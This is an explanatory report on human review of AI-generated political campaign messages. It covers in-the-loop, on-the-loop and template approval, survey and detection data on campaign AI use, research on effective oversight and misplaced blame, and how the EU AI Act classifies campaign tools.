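# Human Review of AI in Political Campaigning: What It Means, Whether It Works and How to Check It

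## How do campaigns use AI, and where can a person step in?

Political campaigns use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the writing, sorting and answering that staff and volunteers used to do by hand. Most of the recent growth comes from generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a written instruction, or prompt. A campaign can use it to write ten versions of a fundraising email or to answer a voter's texted question about property taxes. Related tools sort voters and donors and predict which will respond.

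AI output can be wrong, off-message or deceptive, and it can reach many people before anyone at the campaign has read it. Lawmakers, AI companies and parties have often responded by asking that a person review or direct the system. Human oversight means any arrangement in which people direct, check, correct or stop an AI system. How much checking that involves depends on the stage at which the person steps in, which is easiest to see by following two messages from start to finish.

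### A fundraising email

When a candidate for the US House wants to raise money by email on the night of a debate, the campaign first decides who gets the email. Fortune (2024) reported that Joe Biden's 2024 campaign used AI to model and build audiences, and vendors now sell this as a service. DonorAtlas, one of the companies in the Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot*, advertises its donor-research system as the equal of 1,000 researchers. A person can step in here by reading the selection criteria and taking people off the list. Someone who later sees only the text of the email won't know how the recipients were chosen.

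Next, somebody writes the prompt and supplies the source material, perhaps a debate transcript, some of the candidate's old emails and a list of facts. A person can step in here, but good input does not guarantee good output. *Philadelphia sheriff caught posting over 30 fake news stories generated by ChatGPT* (Dale and Swenson, 2024) describes a campaign that gave its talking points to an outside consultant, who fed them to the chatbot. Sheriff Rochelle Bilal's campaign site then carried more than 30 favourable news stories attributed to the Philadelphia Inquirer and three local broadcasters. The Inquirer's archives contained none of the four stories attributed to it. People had chosen the themes, but apparently nobody checked whether the articles existed.

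The system returns a draft within seconds. Tech for Campaigns, a group that builds digital tools for Democrats, claims that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 cycle, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). That figure does not cover the time a careful check takes. For fast-moving news, the Center for Digital Action, which advises on digital fundraising, recommends that AI produce draft ideas and the team select the framing. It also tells fundraisers to edit AI suggestions with their own judgment and voice.

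When editing an AI draft, a person can compare each claim with its source. Fiona Cahill, a Democratic fundraising director, said in Campaigns & Elections' *Don’t Worry Donors, Fundraising Email Remains a Human Pursuit* that AI sometimes "makes things up that didn't happen". A person can also check text after AI has edited it. Kellan White, an adviser to the Philadelphia congressional candidate Ala Stanford, said he wrote her answers to an endorsement questionnaire himself and then had the chatbot Claude shorten them. The campaign submitted one answer with Claude's closing note still attached, including a warning that its election information might be outdated. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ala Stanford’s congressional campaign used AI to respond to a candidate questionnaire* (2026) quoted the chair of the group behind the questionnaire, who accepted that campaigns use AI for writing but was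 more troubled that nobody had proofread the result.

The next stage is approval, or sign-off, when a named person records a decision to release a message, template or system. Fortune reported that the Biden campaign barred AI-generated content from advertising, social media and similar copy unless a staff member reviewed it. As reported, the rule didn't specify what the reviewer had to check.

Even after approving an email, a person can send it to a small batch first and hold the rest. Once it has gone out, staff cannot take it back, but they can read the replies and complaints and send any correction to the same list. In both Philadelphia cases, outsiders found the problem. Bilal's campaign removed the stories after the Inquirer reported that news outlets could not find them, and White owned up after a reporter posted the stray note on social media.

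### A text conversation

A text exchange begins in much the same way. The campaign picks the phone numbers, and staff or a vendor set up a campaign chatbot, an AI system that converses with voters for a campaign by text, web or voice. During setup, a person can decide what material the chatbot works from, which subjects it must avoid and how it introduces itself. They can also test it with awkward questions before any voter uses it.

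A Republican strategist interviewed in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) said that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases. The AI takes over when the recipient answers. Tom Carroll, chief executive of the texting company Convos, told Javaid that its bots respond within 30 seconds, in any language. Drafting, editing, approval and sending, which took an evening for the email, therefore have to fit into half a minute and repeat with every message the voter sends.

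The volume of replies explains the appeal of using AI to handle them. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, told Javaid that about 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a first message to 100,000 voters would bring 5,000 to 10,000 replies and 500 to 2,000 long conversations. *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not* (Carroll, 2026) argues that handling replies is becoming the main operational problem in texting. Carroll sells a solution to that problem, but Santalucia's figures support his claim.

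A person can still step in during the conversation. Staff can watch it and interrupt, or the campaign can set conditions for escalation, which means handing a conversation or draft from the AI system to a person. A threat, a medical emergency or a question about where to vote might trigger it. The campaign could also have a person send every message and let AI suggest the words. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that he considers it ethical to use AI to guide volunteers or analyse data, but wrong to use it to communicate with voters.

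A bot's errors are harder to correct than errors in an email, because a wrong answer may have gone to one voter or, in slightly different words, to several hundred. The campaign has to search its transcripts to find who received the error, then text them again. The bots also gather data on what voters want, which campaigns use to shape later messages. A person can step in there too, by checking the summary of what voters said against what they typed.

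### In the loop, on the loop and template approval

These points of contact fall into a few basic arrangements. In one, called human in the loop, an AI output has no effect until a person approves it. The Biden campaign's rule is an example, at least on paper, because a staff member had to review an AI-written post before it could go out.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a chatbot might answer voters while a staff member follows the conversations on a screen and can take one over or switch the bot off. If the staff member goes home and the bot keeps texting, there is no longer a human on the loop, because nobody is watching, even though the campaign can still switch the bot off.

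In template approval, a person approves a pattern, prompt or set of source material, and the system then uses it to produce many messages without anyone reviewing each one. A finance director might approve an email with gaps for the donor's town, last gift and favourite issue, and leave the software to write a different paragraph into each copy. Approving a chatbot's instructions and fact sheet before launch is also template approval. A campaign can combine this with other kinds of review, for instance by approving the fact sheet in advance and then having someone watch the conversations.

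The sentence "a human reviewed it" is compatible with all of this. Take a fundraising appeal that software has varied for each of 40,000 donors:

| What the person read | What the person could catch | What goes out unread |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A misleading instruction, a false fact in the source material | All 40,000 messages |
| The template | Bad wording in the fixed text, a risky gap to fill | Whatever the software writes into the gaps |
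| One finished message | Any fault in that message | The other 39,999 |
| A random sample of 200 | Faults that occur often | 39,800 messages, with most of the rare faults |

A campaign could truthfully claim human review in every row. Reading all of the messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 333 hours, so the claim will rarely mean that someone read them all. Checking a sample is more reliable than it looks for finding common faults, but less reliable than it looks for rare ones. If one message in a thousand contains an invented fact, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. For scaled messaging, meaning campaign messages that a campaign produces or sends in large numbers and often varies by recipient, a report of human review isn't very informative unless it specifies what people reviewed.

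### How common AI use is

AI use is now common among professional campaign consultants. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports an online survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, the industry's trade body, conducted from 7 to 15 March 2026. It found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% in the spring of 2025, and 83% used it at least weekly. Daily use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%). Both figures had risen by about 20 points in a year, so the gap had barely changed.

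The margin of error is 6.7 points for the whole sample and about 10 points for either party, since each had only roughly 96 respondents. The gap between the parties is therefore only slightly larger than chance might produce, though the 16-point gap in 2025 is a reason to believe it is real. Also, 57% of respondents were owners or partners, and their daily use of AI may be a poor guide to who drafts routine campaign emails.

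AAPC also asked consultants how AI had been most valuable. Internal work ranked highest, with 38% naming drafting proposals, presentations and client materials, and 37% naming summarising or analysing large volumes of research, news or transcripts. Fewer named writing copy for emails, texts or fundraising appeals (between 20% and 26% in both years). Because the question was about value, the share who use AI for copy may be higher. Still, much of what AI does for a campaign never reaches a voter as text, so a rule about reviewing messages would not cover it.

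Use of agents, tools that carry out several steps with little human direction, was at an earlier stage. Among respondents, 38% had tried them and 13% actively used them. Agents matter for oversight because they can move work between stages without a person passing it along. The consultants have their own reasons for wanting checks. In both years, more than six in ten had run into problems with accuracy or reliability. AI replacing human judgment was among the top three concerns for 24%.

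*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined what campaigns published, whereas surveys record what consultants report about themselves. The researchers identified 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office in the United States between 2023 and 2025. They gathered text and images from campaign websites and X accounts, and 2,076 archived emails from 289 candidates. Many candidates had left no usable material, and the researchers could calculate an AI score for 7,144.

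The researchers checked text with Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a passage as AI, human or mixed, and counted both "AI" and "mixed" as detected AI. They checked images with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The tools flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images. Among the emails, the share was 3.7%, or about 77 messages.

The text figure is more reliable than the image figure, which is weak. Independent evaluations cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues found few false alarms from Pangram, though it does less well on short passages such as X posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the image-detection model on 340 images, half of them AI-generated according to an earlier study's labels. The AI images it missed made up 16.5% of the test set, and the non-AI images it wrongly flagged made up 5.2%. Because only half the set was free of AI, the model wrongly flagged about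 one in ten non-AI images. At that rate, it would flag about 10% of a collection containing no AI images, which is more than the 6.1% they found among campaigns. The error rate on campaign pictures is presumably lower, but nobody can say how many of the flagged images are AI-generated. The researchers call their measures a lower bound on actual use, which is hard to accept for images.

The same weakness affects the comparisons between candidates, which use a "magnitude" score from 0 to 1. The score combines the average AI score of a campaign's text, weighted by length, with the share of its images that the model flagged. Each part counts in proportion to its number of items, so the score for a campaign that posts many images mostly reflects those images. Incumbents scored 0.014 lower than challengers, a relative difference of about a fifth. Republicans scored 0.003 higher than Democrats,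 a much smaller gap than the one in the consultants' survey. Republican consultants may use AI more for work that voters never see, or the detectors may not be sensitive enough to pick up the difference.

Scores rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. The US House average rose from 0.062 to 0.135, but the 2025 figure is based on only a dozen candidates, all in special elections. The rise in state legislative races is based on many more candidates.

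Disclosure was almost absent. A search of the website text for any acknowledgement of AI found only one, a general statement that the site contained AI-created content. In a random sample of 505 X posts with flagged images, none had a disclosure from the candidate or the platform. Some of those images were probably not AI-generated, and most state laws require labels only on deceptive material, so missing disclosures don't prove a violation. Yet the AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reported a consensus among consultants that campaigns should disclose generative content, with doubts only about how to do it.

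Spending records are of limited help in tracing how campaigns use AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues matched 129 candidates to reports of spending on AI tools, but their detectors found AI content for only about half of them. (The paper's figures are inconsistent, with 48% having none in one place and 54% having some in another.) Many of the payments went to tools for outreach or logistics, such as Prompt.io for texting and Otter for transcription, whose use would leave no trace on a website. The study also did not cover video or text messages, and the chatbots work by text message.

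The larger limit of using detectors to measure human review is that they examine only the finished text. An AI draft may pass as human if a staff member thoroughly rewrites it, but a detector will flag a draft that three people read closely and approved unchanged. The share of flagged content therefore can't be used to estimate how much content a person checked.

*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), published by the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on 20 interviews with consultants, AI vendors, technology professionals and others, ten before the 2024 election and ten after it. Jackson and Harper describe AI as a "force multiplier" that helps campaigns create content, translate it and analyse data. A few 2024 campaigns also put AI in direct contact with voters. Three presidential candidates offered chatbot versions of themselves, and a Pennsylvania candidate, Shamaine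 Daniels, used a fully synthetic robocaller.

The interviews suggest that the judgment of campaign staff did more than any formal review step to keep harmful uses of AI in check. Harper told Route Fifty (*AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025) that the main restraint in 2024 was self-imposed, because staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). The Center for Democracy & Technology also gave some credit to AI companies' policies when it summarised the report for its subscribers. Twenty interviews cannot show how widespread the belief was. But this kind of restraint works only while staff expect deception to lose votes, and by late 2025 Harper thought that expectation was breaking down in both parties.

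## What makes oversight more than a signature?

If a rule requires a person to approve every AI-written message, a campaign can comply by having someone click "approve" all day. Whether this review does any good depends on its purpose and on what the reviewer can do.

### One procedure, several purposes

Human review of campaign messages can serve at least five purposes. A reviewer may catch factual errors, such as a wrong voting date or an invented endorsement, or may keep messages within the law, which requires different knowledge. Sign-off can make someone accountable if a message does harm, and it can ensure that the candidate means what goes out in her name. Review also limits how quickly messages go out, because a person can approve only so many in an hour.

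Suppose a candidate for a state senate reads every AI-drafted advertisement herself. One draft says that her opponent voted eleven times to raise property taxes. She wants to campaign on taxes, so she approves it. Her review ensures that she stands behind the ad and that voters know whom to hold responsible. But it fails as a fact check, because she doesn't know whether eleven is correct. A research assistant could check the number against the voting records in an afternoon, but only the candidate can decide whether to campaign on taxes.

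Legal scholars have made the same point about automated decisions in general. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, name nine roles a person might play alongside an algorithm, including correcting it, being accountable for it and adding friction. They warn that combining the two carelessly can produce a system with human slowness and machine inflexibility. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want the person to play, then regulate the person and the machine as one system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without saying what the human achieves. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are.

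Of the purposes of human review, ensuring that the candidate means what she says may be the hardest to achieve by checking finished drafts. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that when a task's legitimacy depends on human judgment, nobody can add accountability and interpretation after the output exists. To tell whether the output is appropriate, the reviewer has to make the whole judgment again while reading a text in which it appears to be already made. The paper instead recommends "human-in-the-lead", in which the person does the task with support from AI.

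Candidates have long delivered speeches that other people wrote, and few voters think this makes them insincere. But a good speechwriter usually asks the candidate what she thinks before drafting, and the candidate can send the draft back. A candidate who gives a chatbot no position and approves whatever it writes has done less, even if she reads every word.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on law, philosophy, psychology and computer science to define effective oversight. They see its main aim as reducing risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

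Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch doesn't have it, and neither does someone with a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In a campaign, a reviewer has only a pseudo-option if the digital director always overrules their rejections.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. The knowledge needn't be perfect. For a text about polling places, it might mean having the county's current list and knowing that chatbots can give outdated addresses.

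An overseer with self-control can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes the ability to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because it works through the other conditions, and they treat time pressure as an obstacle rather than a condition. A competent overseer is more likely to know what to do and to manage to do it. An overseer with only a few seconds may not have time to understand a problem or, in extreme cases, even to press the button. Rules for campaigns should probably still mention both competence and time, since a reviewer's training and hours are easier to check than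 her self-control.

The four conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The EU's AI Act similarly requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but gives little guidance on what makes oversight effective. The definition also comes from conceptual analysis, so it can explain why a reviewer might fail but can't predict how many errors she will miss.

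Some of the obstacles they list are common in campaigns. One is a conflict of roles. A finance director who must raise $50,000 by midnight has a reason not to find problems in the fundraising email. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is partly a rational response to a good system, since checking the next draft looks like a waste of time if the last 500 were fine. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. AI-written campaign copy is nearly always fluent. The remedies it lists are evidence, citations, information about uncertainty, clear criteria and an institution willing to accept the consequences of an override. On the night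 of a debate, those might include losing several hours of donations.

Reviewers can also lose their competence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the skill needed to oversee an AI system through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A press officer who hasn't written a policy statement for two years may become worse at seeing what is wrong with one. This is a plausible worry for campaigns, but they haven't used these tools long enough for there to be clear evidence of it.

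One response to overload is to review fewer outputs and choose them more carefully. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, finds that continuous expert checking is costly and that reviewers may differ over what is correct or acceptable. It recommends selective oversight but does not settle which cases should go to a person. Sterz and colleagues also suggest selecting outputs for review. The review then depends heavily on how outputs are selected. If software sends a reviewer only the texts it flags as risky, she will never see a false claim in a text it doesn't flag.

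### A gate or a switch

A reviewer needs more than a place in the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

Oversight differs from a signature in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If an email needs the communications director's approval, it stays in the queue while she is asleep, but if the software sends it after ten minutes unless she objects, it goes out.

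Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for cases where someone is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" without judgment is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system, and an attentive person on the loop, who monitors it and can step in, may give better protection. That seems right about catching errors. But requiring approval before messages go out has an advantage for campaigns that doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention, because no messages are sent if she stops working.

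Template approval doesn't fit neatly into either description. Baum and Laux describe an "anticipatory" form of control, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Approving a chatbot's fact sheet counts as this kind of control if the campaign later reads transcripts and corrects the sheet. If nobody can revisit the choice, Baum and Laux class it as ordinary design.

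Baum and Laux also discuss the person who both runs a process and oversees it, which is common in a campaign with four staff. This person knows the process well but may lack critical distance. Baum and Laux propose adding someone independent at another level, for example to look for patterns across many decisions, and designing the system to reveal disagreements. They concede that neither measure removes the conflict.

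### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have a stricter idea, "meaningful human control", which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for it.

The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so that its behaviour would change if either did. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was detecting snow in the background, and it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A campaign chatbot that sends voters to the right polling place fails in much the same way if it is repeating an old list that happens to be correct. To track the facts, it must change its answer when the county moves the polling place. It must also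 respond to the candidate's reasons, for example by no longer defending a bill after she withdraws her support.

"Tracing" means that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That same person must be able to understand what the system can do and realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer at a texting company knows that the bot invents details about tax law but thinks the campaign is responsible for what it sends, while the campaign manager accepts responsibility but believes the bot is reliable. Neither person meets both requirements, so the tracing condition fails even if both signed something.

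Neither condition requires a person to approve each message. A well-tested chatbot could in principle meet both while running by itself, and a campaign whose staff hurriedly approve every text could still fail both. A campaign that sets out to deceive could also meet them, because a system can be under human control and still serve a bad purpose.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Weak review may be worse than no review if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have questioned. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after reviewing 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Some of these policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that a person can override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that, according to most of the evidence, people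 can't reliably do any of the tasks these policies give them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed tools.

They also let leaders and vendors shift blame onto the people who use a system. Green's example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had made mistakes, but they hadn't chosen the system.

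Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't look up whether such a prediction is right, but someone reviewing a campaign ad can often check a voting record or a polling address against a source. Green's pessimism about reviewers catching errors may therefore apply only partly to campaigns, and mainly to reviewers who have no sources or no time to open them. The argument about false security applies more directly, since a campaign's claim that its staff review everything is as reassuring as the same claim from a government agency.

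Green would replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. A campaign has no obvious body to give that approval, and letting a public authority approve a candidate's tools would create new risks. The demand for evidence fits campaigns better, as does Green's advice to improve or stop using a tool that nobody trusts without frequent human correction. If a chatbot gets polling places wrong so often that a person has to read each answer, the campaign should stop letting it answer those questions.

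In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off pumps. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, which they needed to know, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Early news coverage still centred on human error.

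Elish's more recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her, and Volvo's built-in safety features were off while Uber's system drove. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down, and the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The driver may well have been careless, but the job was badly designed, because research on automation had long shown that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that usually works.

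Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. For example, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technician could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became widely known. Elish expects misplaced blame when an accident gets heavy publicity immediately. Campaign mistakes often become public that way, in the last weeks before a vote and before anyone has investigated the cause.

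A person who takes the blame for an error is a crumple zone only if they had little chance to prevent it. Kellan White, who took responsibility for the stray AI note in Ala Stanford's questionnaire, could have read the shortened answers before they went out. A volunteer would have been a crumple zone if the campaign had given them two minutes to upload forty questionnaires and then publicly blamed them for a mistake.

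### Planning for reviewers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable but would keep them. Laux borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can reasonably trust a democracy because it doesn't rely on officials being trustworthy, and has elections, courts and divided powers in case they are incompetent or corrupt. Laux would likewise design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or corrupt.

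Laux derives six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability and transparency. They are meant mainly for public institutions, but they suggest some practical steps for a campaign. Before relying on its reviewers, a campaign could test whether they can spot errors. It could have someone outside the fundraising team check a sample of approved messages, replace that person from time to time, and give voters a way to complain. It could also say publicly what its reviewers read.

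These measures have drawbacks. Rotation makes it harder for checkers to grow too close to the people they check, but it also removes them just as they become good at the work. Adding a second reviewer may guard against one person's bad motives, but Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less certain about their effect on competence. They would not, for example, give more time to a reviewer who has only twelve seconds per message.

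Naming one responsible person may also be worthwhile even when that person will miss most errors. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) notes that a human in the loop gives people confidence that someone would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. Much of that incentive takes effect before anything is drafted. A campaign manager who knows that her name will be on the record may choose a better vendor, keep the chatbot away from election procedures or refuse to send 40,000 variations of an email. A test of how many errors she catches would not measure these decisions. Naming her also gives reporters and voters someone to question.

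Sterz and colleagues caution that although people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, they may stop overriding the system if they have to file a report each time. A sensible rule would therefore require a record of approvals as well as rejections. The larger danger is naming the wrong person as accountable. Naming whoever clicked last creates the crumple zone that Green and Elish describe. Naming a senior person who chose the system answers much of their objection.

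### Two reviewers

Suppose a campaign volunteer approves 300 AI-written texts to voters an hour, while the same campaign's communications director approves one television advertisement that comes with a source for each claim.

| Condition | Volunteer | Communications director |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Can reject a text but can't change the prompt, the pace or the source material | Can rewrite, delay or cancel the ad |
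| Access to the facts | Sees the text without its sources | Sees each claim beside its source |
| Competence | May not know the candidate's record or election law | Knows the record and can call a lawyer |
| Time | 12 seconds per text | An hour or more, if the deadline allows |
| Motive to object | Every rejection slows the queue | Her job is at risk if the ad is false, but she also wants it to hit hard |

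At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 30-word text takes seven or eight seconds to read. The volunteer then has four or five seconds to judge it and click. She can catch a garbled sentence, an insult or a text addressed to "[FIRST NAME]", but she can't check whether the candidate voted for a particular bill. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she lacks the knowledge needed to be morally responsible for a false claim about that vote, even though the campaign's records would show that she approved the text.

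Her work does slow the campaign down. At her pace, 40,000 texts would take 133 hours of volunteer time, while software alone might need minutes. The campaign could help her check better by letting her pause the whole run, showing her the source of each claim and giving her a minute for each text. The extra time would raise the total to 667 hours, and the campaign would probably respond by sending fewer texts or no longer reviewing each one.

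The director comes much closer to meeting the conditions, and tracing also works if she knows how the AI produced the draft. But she wants to win, so she may accept a misleading comparison because every number in it is correct. If the AI also supplied the sources, she has to open them, since a chatbot can invent those too, as one did with the news stories on Sheriff Bilal's website. A colleague with no stake in the ad could check the sources instead. Only the candidate, or someone who has asked her, can say whether she means what the ad says.

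## What does EU law require?

European Union law has no general rule that a person must approve AI-written campaign messages, but several narrower rules give human review different roles. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes strict duties on some campaign tools, including human oversight. It also requires a label on certain AI-written text unless a person has reviewed it. Other laws restrict automated decisions about individuals and the targeting of political advertisements.

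The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses it. If a political party buys a chatbot from a texting company, the company is the provider and the party is the deployer. A party that builds a chatbot for its own use is both.

### Which campaign tools are high-risk

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour in one. It excludes systems whose output people "are not directly exposed to", such as tools for campaign administration and logistics.

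A system must therefore have the right purpose and reach people directly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain how the Commission interprets both conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong sign of how the Commission will judge systems.

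A system's purpose is the use its provider intends, including any use it advertises. The system doesn't have to change any votes to count. Voting behaviour includes turnout, so a bot that only urges supporters to vote, or encourages people to stay at home, would count. The same rules apply to local and national elections, and to parties and advocacy groups that use the system. A social media feed that happens to recommend political posts does not count, even if it affects opinions, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

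The Commission's examples classify campaign tools as follows:

| Tool | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy | High-risk | It talks to voters in order to change their opinions |
| AI that targets and delivers political ads | High-risk | Its purpose is to influence potential voters |
| AI app that matches voters with parties | High-risk | Its recommendations can steer their choice |
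| Tool that schedules rallies or manages volunteers | Not high-risk | It does administrative or logistical work |
| Tool that predicts who will donate | Not high-risk | Voters don't see its output |
| Tool that drafts messages for a party to review and deliver | Not high-risk | It helps prepare material and doesn't send it |
| Tone checker for text that people wrote | Covered by point 8(b), but may be exempt | It only improves finished human work |

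The targeting example shows that "directly exposed" has a fairly wide meaning, since a voter sees the advertisement but not the calculation that selected her. A donor-prediction tool also selects people, but they are not considered directly exposed to its output. This is probably because the donor tool gives staff a list, while the advertising system itself determines what appears on the voter's screen.

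Fundraising appeals are harder to classify, and the draft doesn't cover them. The purpose of an email requesting €20 is to raise money, so a tool built only to write and send such emails may fall outside point 8(b). That argument is weaker if the emails also attack an opponent, as many do.

The tone checker may escape through a separate exemption in Article 6(3). A provider can use it if the system does one of four things:

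- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A checker that flags unclear wording in a speech or suggests a warmer phrase fits the second description. A checker that replaces the speech's argument does not, because the result would differ materially from what the person wrote. The provider decides whether its system meets the conditions, although the Commission wants them read narrowly. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. If the checker predicts what each voter fears and rewrites the speech for that voter, it is evaluating people and remains high-risk.

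General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT stay outside point 8(b) if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. A campaign that sets one up to argue for its candidate changes the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the act. The AI company would normally have to give the new provider documentation and technical access. However, Article 25 releases the company from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments kept this exception (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A campaign with four staff could therefore take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

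### Does a reviewer change the classification?

According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it can't change the system's purpose. So a provider of a persuasive chatbot can't avoid the rules by telling customers to have someone approve its replies. The draft's position makes sense because the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight also took a system out of the high-risk category, any provider that met the requirement would no longer be subject to it.

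Yet the draft excludes a drafting tool from the category, and it describes a party that reviews and delivers the tool's text. At first sight, the exclusion seems to depend on a human reviewer.

The two positions are consistent if the deciding factor is whether the system itself sends text to voters. A drafting tool gives its text to campaign staff, and voters see it only if someone chooses to send it. On this reading, the tool would fall outside point 8(b) even if staff sent everything unread, while a chatbot that sends its own replies would be covered no matter how many people monitored it.

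The European Commission takes a similar view of directness under Article 50(1) of the act. Since 2 August 2026, this article has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an interaction is not direct if another person passes on what the AI wrote.

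But the Commission excludes drafting tools for a different reason, that they are not "intended to influence the outcome of an election". This is hard to accept, because parties want slogans mainly to influence elections. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of the tone checker. The Commission concedes that a tool for polishing a slogan is arguably intended to influence an election, so it relies on the exemption for that tool, but it apparently sees no need for the exemption when a tool writes the whole slogan. The final guidelines would be more coherent if they excluded both tools on the ground that neither sends anything to voters.

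Even then, one common arrangement would be difficult to classify. If a system writes a persuasive reply to each voter's text and waits for a volunteer to press "send", it could be a high-risk chatbot with a reviewer added or a drafting tool whose user delivers the messages. The draft doesn't settle this, but the emphasis on intended purpose suggests that a system able to hold conversations by itself is high-risk even if a customer turns on an approval setting. A system that cannot send anything without a person is closer to the drafting example.

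A provider could choose the second design for this reason. The volunteer who approves 300 texts an hour might then keep the system outside the rules that would have required a competent overseer. This is the most serious weakness in the Commission's position, because even if the distinction between review and delivery is defensible, a person can deliver a text with a single click.

The Commission's guidelines on chatbot disclosure handle the same problem better. They warn against using the mere possibility of human review as a reason not to tell people about the AI. Replies are exempt from disclosure only if people have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation. The draft on high-risk systems sets no comparable standard for a party's review of AI-written material, but for systems that compare new decisions with old ones, it defines "proper" review as meaningful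 and comprehensive. Applying that standard to drafting tools would make it harder to avoid the rules by approving text with a click.

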